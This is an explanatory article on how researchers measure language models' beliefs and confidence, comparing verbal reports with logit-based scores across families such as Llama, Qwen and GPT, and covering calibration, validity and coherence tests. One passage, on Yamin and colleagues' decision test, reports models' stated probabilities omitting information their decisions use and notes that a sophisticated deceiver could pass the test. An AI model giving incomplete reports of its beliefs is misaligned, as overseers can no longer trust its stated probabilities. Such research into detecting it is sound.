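# Comparing beliefs across language model families: the validity of verbal and logit-based measures

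## Two ways to measure what a language model believes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers have two main ways to measure what a model believes or how sure it is of an answer. They can ask the model and record the number or phrase in its reply (a verbal measure), or they can read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers (a logit-based measure). Either way they end up with a number between 0 and 1, which they often compare between models from different companies, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The validity of these comparisons depends on how each number is produced.

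### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

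Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over all the tokens being considered. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change them. For a multiple-choice question, researchers often sum over only the option tokens and use the chosen option's probability as the model's confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*.

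Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that human raters prefer. Next-token training rewards a model for matching how often each continuation occurs. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF instead encourages the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer.

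A model family is a set of models from one developer that largely share training data, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) and training recipe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for models from one provider that typically share a pre-training method but differ in size and in whether they have been instruction-tuned. Several current families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, have both base and post-trained versions, and *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests such pairs side by side. Models that share a family name can still differ in training data, so a 2023 finding about "Llama" may not hold for later Llama models. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama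 3 on 15.6 trillion, with mathematics and reasoning making up a quarter of the Llama 3 mix.

### One proposition, two models

A researcher wants to measure how strongly two post-trained models from different families, Model X and Model Y, believe the true proposition "Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart". For the verbal measure, she asks each model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the proposition is true and records the reply. For the logit-based measure, she asks each model whether the proposition is true or false and reads the logits of the tokens "True" and "False" at the position where the answer would begin. The numbers below are invented.

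| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the reply | 95 | 80 |
| Logit of "True" | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Logit of "False" | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of "True" after softmax | 0.73 | 0.98 |

For Model X the softmax gives $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 7.39/10.11$, or 0.73. For Model Y it gives $148.4/151.1$, or 0.98. Model X therefore believes the proposition more strongly by the verbal measure, but Model Y does by the logit-based measure. Post-training may have favoured high round numbers in Model X's replies, or stretched the distance between Model Y's logits. The table doesn't rule out that both models believe the proposition equally strongly. To compare them, a researcher would need measurement invariance, which means that equal belief yields the same expected score in both models.

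Reversals like this one happen with real models. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured how confident three post-trained models were in their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Their logit-based measure was the entropy of the option probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the Qwen2.5 model had an entropy of 0.131 and the Llama 3.1 model 0.457, so Qwen was more certain by this measure. But when the researchers prompted the models for the probability that their answer was correct, Qwen's replies averaged 68.7% and Llama's 91.8%. The order also reversed on the other two question sets. Accuracy does not explain the reversal. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Qwen was right more often (82.5% against 75.9%), but its stated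 confidence averaged 39.0%, against 91.1% for Llama.

The True/False format in the example hides a problem with free answers, where token probabilities express uncertainty over ways of wording a claim and not over the claim itself (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*). *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", although they are the same answer. Token probabilities can also be high for a false sentence if its words fit together naturally, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

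### Belief in a proposition and confidence in an answer

The Canberra example concerns belief in a proposition the researcher chose, and the experiment with Qwen and Llama concerns confidence in an answer the model chose. These are different quantities, though studies often treat them as one. They are closely related for a true-or-false question. If a model gives probability $p$ to "True" and answers with the likelier option, its confidence in that answer is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Confidence computed this way cannot fall below 0.5 (or 0.25 with four options), whereas belief in a proposition can fall to zero. A model with $p = 0.9$ and a model with $p = 0.1$ both have confidence 0.9, though they disagree about Canberra. Two families could therefore have the same average confidence on a thousand questions and hold opposite views on many of them.

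Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) made a related distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" after a prompt that shows a question and a proposed answer. They regard it as a question about the world, even when the model itself proposed the answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before any answer is proposed. They regard this as a question about the model, and they had to train an extra output to estimate it. They caution that this output might learn how hard questions are in general rather than which ones this particular model can answer.

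P(True) also depended on where the proposed answer came from. The models had more trouble judging their own samples than options written by people, and without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) for their own samples was typically close to 50%. So evidence that a measure captures a model's confidence in its own answers does not show that it captures the model's belief in propositions in general. Most of the available evidence is about confidence, because researchers can check answers against a key.

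### Calibration and discrimination

Checking against a key gives two standards. A score has good calibration if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies: answers given 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its size:

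$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

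Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. It assigns 90% confidence to five answers, four of them correct, and 60% to the other five, two of them correct. Accuracy is 80% in the upper bin and 40% in the lower, so confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 and 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is the average of these differences, 0.15. The AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, or 0.71. The table compares this score with two others for the same ten answers.

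| Confidence in the six correct answers | Confidence in the four incorrect answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| four at 90%, two at 60% | one at 90%, three at 60% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| all at 95% | all at 85% | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| all at 60% | all at 60% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The score in the middle row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its calibration is terrible because it puts 85% on answers that are never right. The score in the bottom row is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%. Poor calibration is the easier defect to fix, since anyone with an answer key can relabel 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong" without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Relabelling can't help the bottom row's score identify errors,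 because that score is the same for every answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. If a base model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its training loss, so training should already have done so. Post-training has no such correction. In the experiments of Proskurina and colleagues, instruction tuning raised the ECE of logit-based confidence on MMLU from 1.2% to 22.3% for Mistral, from 4.4% to 21.3% for Qwen and from 0.5% to 5.9% for Llama, while accuracy hardly changed for Mistral and Qwen. The ECE of verbal confidence fell from 40.8% to 29.8% for Qwen but rose from 16.6% to 23.7% for Llama. Three models is a small sample, but it is enough to show that post-training does not always shift the calibration of the two measures in the same direction, or by the same amount in each family.

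Early studies of both measures focused on calibration. In 2020 Jiang, Araki and colleagues, in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, reported good calibration for base models of up to 52 billion parameters, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters. RLHF versions looked badly calibrated until the researchers divided all logits by 2.5 before the softmax. The same year Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence level after its answers to arithmetic problems, and the levels stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of problem absent from the training. In 2023 Tian and colleagues prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for probabilities without special training, and found these typically better calibrated than the models' answer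 probabilities. They had to estimate the answer probabilities from ten sampled answers because many of the companies did not release token probabilities. Also in 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in their replies was well above their accuracy, mostly between 80% and 100% and often in multiples of five. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

### Construct validity and reliability

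A score can predict correct answers without measuring belief. Psychologists face the same problem when they study quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They call the unobserved quantity the construct, which here is the model's degree of belief. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and the psychologist Lin (2027) applies it to language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*. Validity applies to an interpretation of scores, not to the instrument, so a questionnaire that measures anxiety in people does not necessarily measure anything in a model that can fill it in. Similarly, evidence that a prompt elicits belief from Llama models is not yet evidence that it does so from Qwen models.

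Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement under equivalent conditions. It limits what any validity study can find, because the correlation between a score and a criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Lin calculates that a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to about 0.63. Repeating an identical prompt is a weak test of reliability, because a model set to output its most probable token each time will return nearly the same reply. Changing the surrounding text is a stricter test. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and varied only the text in front of them. The average token probability of those answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt under which the models had generated them. Some rise is expected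 in that prompt, but the AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers had changed too.

High reliability does not establish validity either. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time and reveals little about the water. A similar problem can be harder to notice in a belief score. Suppose that Model X's replies depend on how often the first city in the sentence occurs in its training text. Canberra, a national capital, occurs often, so the reply is 95 from day to day and under most rewordings. The reply would also be 95 for the false statement "Canberra lies further south than Hobart", because the score measures how familiar the city's name is.

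A similar effect may explain an odd result in Zhang and colleagues' data on models' confidence in their own answers. On a task involving humorous alterations of names, accuracy was relatively low, yet verbal and logit-based confidence correlated more closely than on most other tasks. They suspect that confidence may have tracked how familiar the names looked, even when the model picked the wrong option. If they are right, two measures can agree because they share an error, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures belief.

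## What a score must do to count as a measure of belief

To defend a belief score, a researcher has to say what it means for a model to have a belief, and then show that the score behaves as a measure of belief in that sense should. Philosophers offer three main accounts of model belief. These accounts lead to different tests, and a score can pass one account's tests and fail another's.

### Mental states, internal representations and patterns of behaviour

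A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, such as being 80% sure that Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who report a model's confidence usually mean literally that the model has the same kind of mental state as a person with a credence, and that this state, together with the model's preferences, causes its behaviour. They reject the weaker reading that confidence is shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions that have nothing to do with which token comes next. They also reject the reading that it refers to any number a researcher can extract and calibrate, whatever lies behind it, because researchers often say they want honest models and recognise that a model could achieve good calibration just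 by imitating a well-calibrated person. On the literal account, a measure has to track an inner state of the model.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models say about their own confidence, because training teaches models to mimic human language, and a model that does this well would talk about confidence whether or not it had any. Probes provide better evidence. A probe is a small separate network that researchers train to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether a sentence is true. Probes beat chance, so the activations contain information about truth. But a probe would also beat chance if the activations encoded how much the model wanted each sentence to be true, provided these desires correlated with the truth. And even if the activations encode something like a belief that a sentence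 is true or false, it need not come in degrees, as a credence does.

A second account, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. According to the summary in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, such representations should be true where one would expect the system to have true beliefs, fit together logically, occur across different domains, and typically help to produce the system's output. A representation that marked both "Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart" and its negation as true would fail the coherence criterion, even if it was accurate on sentences without "not".

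Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these criteria for states inside the network, but each has a rough counterpart for verbal and logit-based scores, which are outputs. Accuracy corresponds to calibration and discrimination. Coherence means the scores obey the rules of probability. Uniformity means they relate to belief in the same way across subjects and prompts, and use means they predict what the model goes on to do.

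According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this account, a driver who slows down before every bend believes that the road is slippery, whatever is going on in her head. The definition may be too easy to satisfy because, as Wilder argues in *do llms have beliefs*, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. If a model puts a patient's risk of disease at 90% and then advises against a harmless test, an observer could always explain the advice by assuming that the model hates tests. Attributing beliefs is therefore informative only alongside some standard for how a rational agent's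 beliefs, statements and actions should fit together.

The accounts are compatible to some extent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examine both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

### The sceptical argument about current methods

Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to detect them. Their main premise is that a method provides evidence of a credence only if some mechanism lets the credence affect what the researcher records. They apply this premise to verbal reports, repeated sampling and token probabilities.

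A model usually produces a verbal report by sampling tokens from its output distribution. The number in the reply is therefore one of several it could have given, and chance determines whether it is the right one.

Requiring an instrument to give the same reading every time is too strict, though. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram still measures weight. Random variation makes a single report less reliable, but a researcher can reduce its effect by averaging many reports. Keeling and Street themselves accept that a single human report is also an unreliable guide to the exact credence behind it.

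With repeated sampling, a researcher might infer a credence of about 95% if 95 of 100 replies name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*. But the count depends on settings the user chooses. One is the temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1, Model X in the Canberra example answers "True" 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the share is 88%, and at temperature 2 it is 62%. The weights are the same each time, so presumably any belief they encode is too. Another setting, top-p sampling, restricts the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together exceed p. A value near 0 makes the answers almost identical.

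Keeling and Street consider the reply that sampling at temperature 1 with p = 1 is not arbitrary, because it reproduces the distribution the model learned in training. They accept that this removes the distortion, but still see no positive reason why the share of answers should match the credence. The reply is also less convincing for post-trained models. The RLHF models of Kadavath and colleagues looked calibrated at temperature 2.5, so it isn't obvious that temperature 1 is the right setting for revealing belief. If the right setting differs between families, sampling them all at temperature 1 treats them unequally.

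Token probabilities apply to wordings, not claims, so a researcher needs a bridge principle to turn them into a credence. Suppose that a model, when asked whether Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant tokens 0.03. The three principles that Keeling and Street discuss give different credences for these invented numbers.

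| Bridge principle | Credence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | "Sure" gives the same answer |
| Sum over all affirmative tokens | 0.65 | Affirmative and negative tokens don't add up to 1 |
| Affirmative tokens divided by affirmative plus negative tokens | 0.65/0.85 = 0.76 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the proposition |

A researcher who wanted to include "Probably" would have to combine the 12% chance that the model says it with the degree of belief it expresses, and there is no obvious way to do this. The probabilities also change if the researcher rewords the question as "Is it true that Canberra has more inhabitants than Hobart?", so tying a principle to any one wording is arbitrary.

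Researchers can avoid part of this problem by instructing the model to answer only "True" or "False", which usually leaves little probability for other words. A more general objection is that all three principles require the credence to equal the computed number, but measurement rarely needs such an equality. For example, a thermometer measures temperature because the height of its mercury rises with temperature in a regular way. Similarly, a score can measure belief if a stable rule, called the link function, turns the underlying degree of belief into the score. Researchers can look for evidence of this function without first knowing the mechanism. The sceptical argument is still a good reason not to assume that the score equals the belief, or that the link function is the same in two families.

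### Testing a reported probability against decisions

One way to look for such evidence is to compare a model's reports with its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, start from the idea that a complete report of a belief sums up everything the model knows about the outcome. Once an observer knows the report, the model's decision should then reveal nothing more about what is true. In symbols:

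$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E(\theta \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the information about a case, $\theta$ is the true state (say, whether a patient is ill), $a$ is the model's action and $P_E$ is the probability it reports. The symbol $\perp$ means that the action and the true state are statistically independent given the report.

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. In a separate conversation, it diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill and the other 60 as healthy. If the reports were complete, about 30% of each group should be ill, or 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60. If the true numbers are instead 20 and 10, the reports are still perfectly calibrated, but the diagnoses drew on information that the reports left out.

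Yamin and colleagues prove that the independence condition holds for any agent that roughly maximises expected utility, whatever it prefers and even if its choices are partly random. They assume that preferences depend only on the action and the true state. If preferences could also depend on the details of each case, any behaviour would fit some set of preferences. Their second condition, monotonicity, is that as the reported probability of illness rises, choices should shift towards actions worth more when the patient is ill. A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the independence test, so both conditions are necessary. When both hold, some near-rational agent who held the reported beliefs would behave as the model does.

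Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four diagnostic tasks. The heart disease and diabetes tasks used real patient data, while the tasks on fever and crying in children used cases from probability models built by a paediatric expert. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The models gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test, and recalibrating the reported probabilities didn't change this. Nine combinations strictly met the monotonicity test, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated it.

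The size of the failures varied by model. Yamin and colleagues trained a standard prediction algorithm to predict illness from the report alone, and then from the report and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15.2% for Llama, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The confidence intervals for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning included zero. On these tasks, a reported probability seems to capture less of what guides Llama's decisions than of what guides GPT-5's. Llama 4 Scout is also much smaller than DeepSeek R1, so the results can't separate the effects of family and capability.

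Noise or rounding would make a model fail the test even if it isn't hiding anything. If a model's belief is 0.33 and it reports 0.30, a decision based on the belief contains information that the rounding removed. Passing doesn't prove much either. Yamin and colleagues compare it to failing to falsify the report, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

### One latent belief behind sixteen responses

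Smolin and Wilder test the interpretationist idea more directly. (Their study shares an author with the one by Yamin and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.) They collected 16 responses from a model about each case and checked whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of them. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. The model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and GPT families.

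The 16 responses consist of one numerical probability, two judgements on five-category scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. One of the decisions is a plain recommendation, and the other 12 cover four probability thresholds, each framed in three ways. For the 20% threshold in the kidney domain, the first framing is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. In the second, a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening. The third is a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected value would use the same 20% threshold in all three.

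The latent belief $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder model the numerical report as a draw from a Beta distribution, which produces numbers in that range:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\bigr)$$

The reports average $z$, and they cluster more tightly around it when $\phi$ is larger. Each yes-or-no decision $j$ follows

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

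In this equation, $\text{logit}(p)$ means $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds, not the raw token scores of the same name. The parameter $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the model switches from no to yes as its belief rises. The two answers are equally likely at the fitted decision threshold, $z = \text{logit}^{-1}(-\alpha_j/\beta_j)$. The equations treat the responses as independent once $z$ is known, so $z$ must account for any dependence between them.

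For example, suppose the 20% screening rule has $\alpha = 2.77$ and $\beta = 2$, while the equivalent bet has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 2$. The fitted thresholds are then 0.20 and 0.50. A model with a belief of 0.30 would recommend screening with probability 0.75 but accept the bet with probability 0.16. The same belief predicts both answers, even though they seem contradictory.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the parameters on some of the cases. On new cases they inferred $z$ from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, or did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends the AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number or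 more flexible curves made almost no difference, which supports using a single belief. For the most capable models, the predictions also remained accurate on framings and domains left out of the fitting.

In the best models, a single verbal probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other available responses achieved together, measured from the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the other responses together reached a concordance of 0.90 and the verbal probability alone reached 0.88, the share would be 0.38/0.40, or 95%. This is good evidence against the worry that random sampling makes reports uninformative, at least for capable models on tasks like these. It does not settle whether the models literally have credences, and Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

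Their results also leave it unclear where the belief resides. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could write out a probability estimate each time and then apply the decision rule to it. In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, then collected five probability reports after each passage. Differences between the passages typically accounted for about half the variation in the reports on a given case. Some of the apparent noise in a model's belief may therefore be a real difference between runs. None of the 16 responses is a logit-based score, so the study supports only verbal measures.

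Smolin and Wilder plot the fitted thresholds for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The thresholds for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, were closest to the instructed ones and barely changed with the framing. The weaker models' thresholds were further from the instructed ones and changed between framings with equivalent payoffs. They were often higher for bets, which could reflect risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can still have degrees of belief, but that these may not be probabilities, and that the models' reports therefore indicate the direction of a belief better than its exact size.

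For comparisons between families, the main limitation is that the numerical report anchors the scale of $z$. Suppose two models make identical decisions, but one reports 0.9 wherever the other reports 0.7. The fitted $z$ would be about 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, the fitted thresholds would shift to compensate, and the equations could predict both models equally well. High concordance therefore shows that each model is consistent with itself, but not that the same $z$ represents the same belief in both, which matters when applying one threshold to several models. Thresholds that are all higher than instructed might be a sign of inflated reports, but a model reluctant to act would produce the same pattern.

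Missing data also make the comparison uneven. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which their software could read all 16 responses. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but for Llama 3.1 70B they kept 95.8% of the kidney cases, 79.8% of the experiments and 63.0% of the Werewolf games. If unreadable responses were most common where Llama was least coherent, the remaining 315 games make it look more coherent than it is.

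### Probability rules and incoherent beliefs

The tests above compare reports with decisions. Another approach is to compare a model's confidence scores with each other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do this with a set of tests called CoherenceBench. Three of the tests come from the rules of probability:

- Confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1.
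- Confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step, given the correct first answer.
- Confidence in a two-step question should not exceed confidence in the second step alone, given the correct first answer.

For example, a model asked "Where was the author of *Emma* born?" must identify Jane Austen and then her birthplace, so it shouldn't be more confident in its answer than when asked "Where was Jane Austen born?"

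Matta and colleagues ran their main experiment on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They compared verbal confidence, a logit-based score computed from the probabilities of "True" and "False", and a sampling measure (the share of 16 sampled answers with the same meaning). The sampling measure broke the third rule on 31% of questions, compared with 4.9% for saturated scores, which crowd at the top of the scale. The lower figure isn't evidence of coherence, because scores that are all close to 1 can't differ much from one question to another. Such scores also satisfy the multiplication rule easily, because 1 × 1 = 1.

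A model's confidence in different answers to the same question should add up to 1, but the total missed 1 by an average of 5.06 for the verbal measure and 4.13 for the logit-based measure. A total can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so these averages must come mostly from totals far above it. The sampling measure satisfies this rule automatically, since shares of a sample always add up to 1. It also separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 for the verbal measure and 0.596 for the logit-based measure.

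A rule can be broken because the beliefs are inconsistent or because the measure is flawed, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. The sampling measure reflects belief only if the share of answers equals the model's credence, and Keeling and Street could find no mechanism linking the two. Chance may also explain some violations. With 16 samples and a true share of one half, the standard error of the measured share is 0.125, so two equal confidences will often look different.

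The results for other models are too imprecise to rank families. The sampling measure broke the third rule on 40% of questions for Llama 3 8B, 28% for Llama 3.3 70B, 24% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 23% for Gemma 3 27B, with standard errors of about 7 to 8 percentage points. The verbal totals differed more between models, missing 1 by an average of 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B and 7.50 for Qwen3 14B. But the total also grows with the number of different answers a model produces, so the gap may not come from how the two models state their confidence.

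Matta and colleagues conclude that current confidence estimates cannot be interpreted as coherent probabilities. They defend the rules of probability with a classic betting argument. Someone who is 90% sure of one answer should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that answer is right. If they are also 80% sure of a rival answer, they should be willing to pay 80 cents for a similar ticket on that one. The two tickets cost $1.70 together, but at most one can pay out, so the buyer loses at least 70 cents. The argument shows that incoherence can lose an agent money, but not that an incoherent agent has no beliefs.

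People are incoherent too. Smolin and Wilder note that human choices also change with the framing of a problem and that the probabilities people state don't obey the axioms of probability. Few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs, because beliefs still explain much of what they do. By the same standard, a model's incoherence is evidence that it lacks beliefs only to the extent that it makes the model's behaviour hard to predict.

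Experiments by Yamin and colleagues support treating the two questions separately. They checked whether a model's overall probability of illness equalled the weighted average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients, as the rules of probability require. The gap was typically much larger for the models than for a prediction algorithm trained on the true probabilities, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can apparently act on a reported belief that is inconsistent with its other beliefs.

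Incoherence limits what researchers can do with the scores. They can't calculate expected losses from confidences that add up to 6, or treat the step from 0.8 to 0.9 as ten percentage points of belief. The scores may still rank a model's answers from less to more confident, but ranking each model's answers separately doesn't show which of two models holds a given belief more strongly.

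## Logit-based measures and what changes them between families

The four common logit-based measures all use the softmax probabilities that a model computes at one or more positions in a text. They differ in which tokens' probabilities the researcher reads and how she combines those probabilities.

### Four formulas

For a multiple-choice prompt $x$ with lettered options, the option-letter probability is the chosen letter's share of the probability on all the letters, read at the position where the reply would begin:

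$$c_{\text{letter}} = \max_k \frac{P(k \mid x)}{\sum_j P(j \mid x)}$$

P(True) also works for a free answer $y$, which a second prompt presents for the model to judge. Matta and colleagues use the normalised form:

$$c_{\text{true}} = \frac{P(\text{True} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{True} \mid x, y) + P(\text{False} \mid x, y)}$$

The logit-based score in the Canberra example has the same form, with a proposition in place of the question and answer.

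The full-answer likelihood needs no question about truth. The researcher appends the answer, with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, to the prompt and runs the model over the whole text. She reads the probability of each answer token given everything before it and multiplies them:

$$L(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

An answer's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give a likelihood of 0.35. The length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by taking the geometric mean, $L(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For the ten-token answer, this is 0.9. These scores are not probabilities, because the scores of rival answers can sum to more than 1. For example, two rival two-token answers with likelihoods of 0.49 would each score 0.7, for a total of 1.4.

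The division in the first two formulas hides how likely the model was to use any of the permitted tokens. Suppose Model X gives "True" a probability of 0.06 and "False" 0.02, while Model Y gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Both models score 0.75. But Model X had a 92% chance of starting its reply with something else, such as "Sure" or the first word of a refusal, so its score describes a choice it would rarely have made. Reporting the total probability of the permitted tokens next to the score exposes the problem. That total is 0.08 for Model X and 1.00 for Model Y.

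### First tokens and written answers

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the answer the model goes on to write. It studied the choice of an answer, not confidence in it. The paper tested six post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. When the models were told to give only a single letter on MMLU, the two answers differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B, and between 9.0% and 15.1% for the three Mistral models. The accuracy gap between families also depended on the method. Mistral 7B v0.2 was 12.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 2 7B by written answers and 18.3 points more accurate by first tokens.

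On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to give an opinion. Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time when the prompt contained a sample question answered with "C", compared with 32.1% when the model was instructed to start with a single letter. Its written answers were more evenly spread.

Part of the mismatch between logit-based and written answers comes from reading the logits at the wrong position. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 models always began their replies with a space token, and that Gemma 7B usually repeated the word "Answer:" first. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% when measured from the first token and 50.8% when measured from the written answer. Reading Llama's second token and Gemma's third made the choices slightly more robust to changes in the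 prompt, but the written answers were still more robust. For Mistral 7B, which usually began with the letter as instructed, first-token and written answers were about equally robust.

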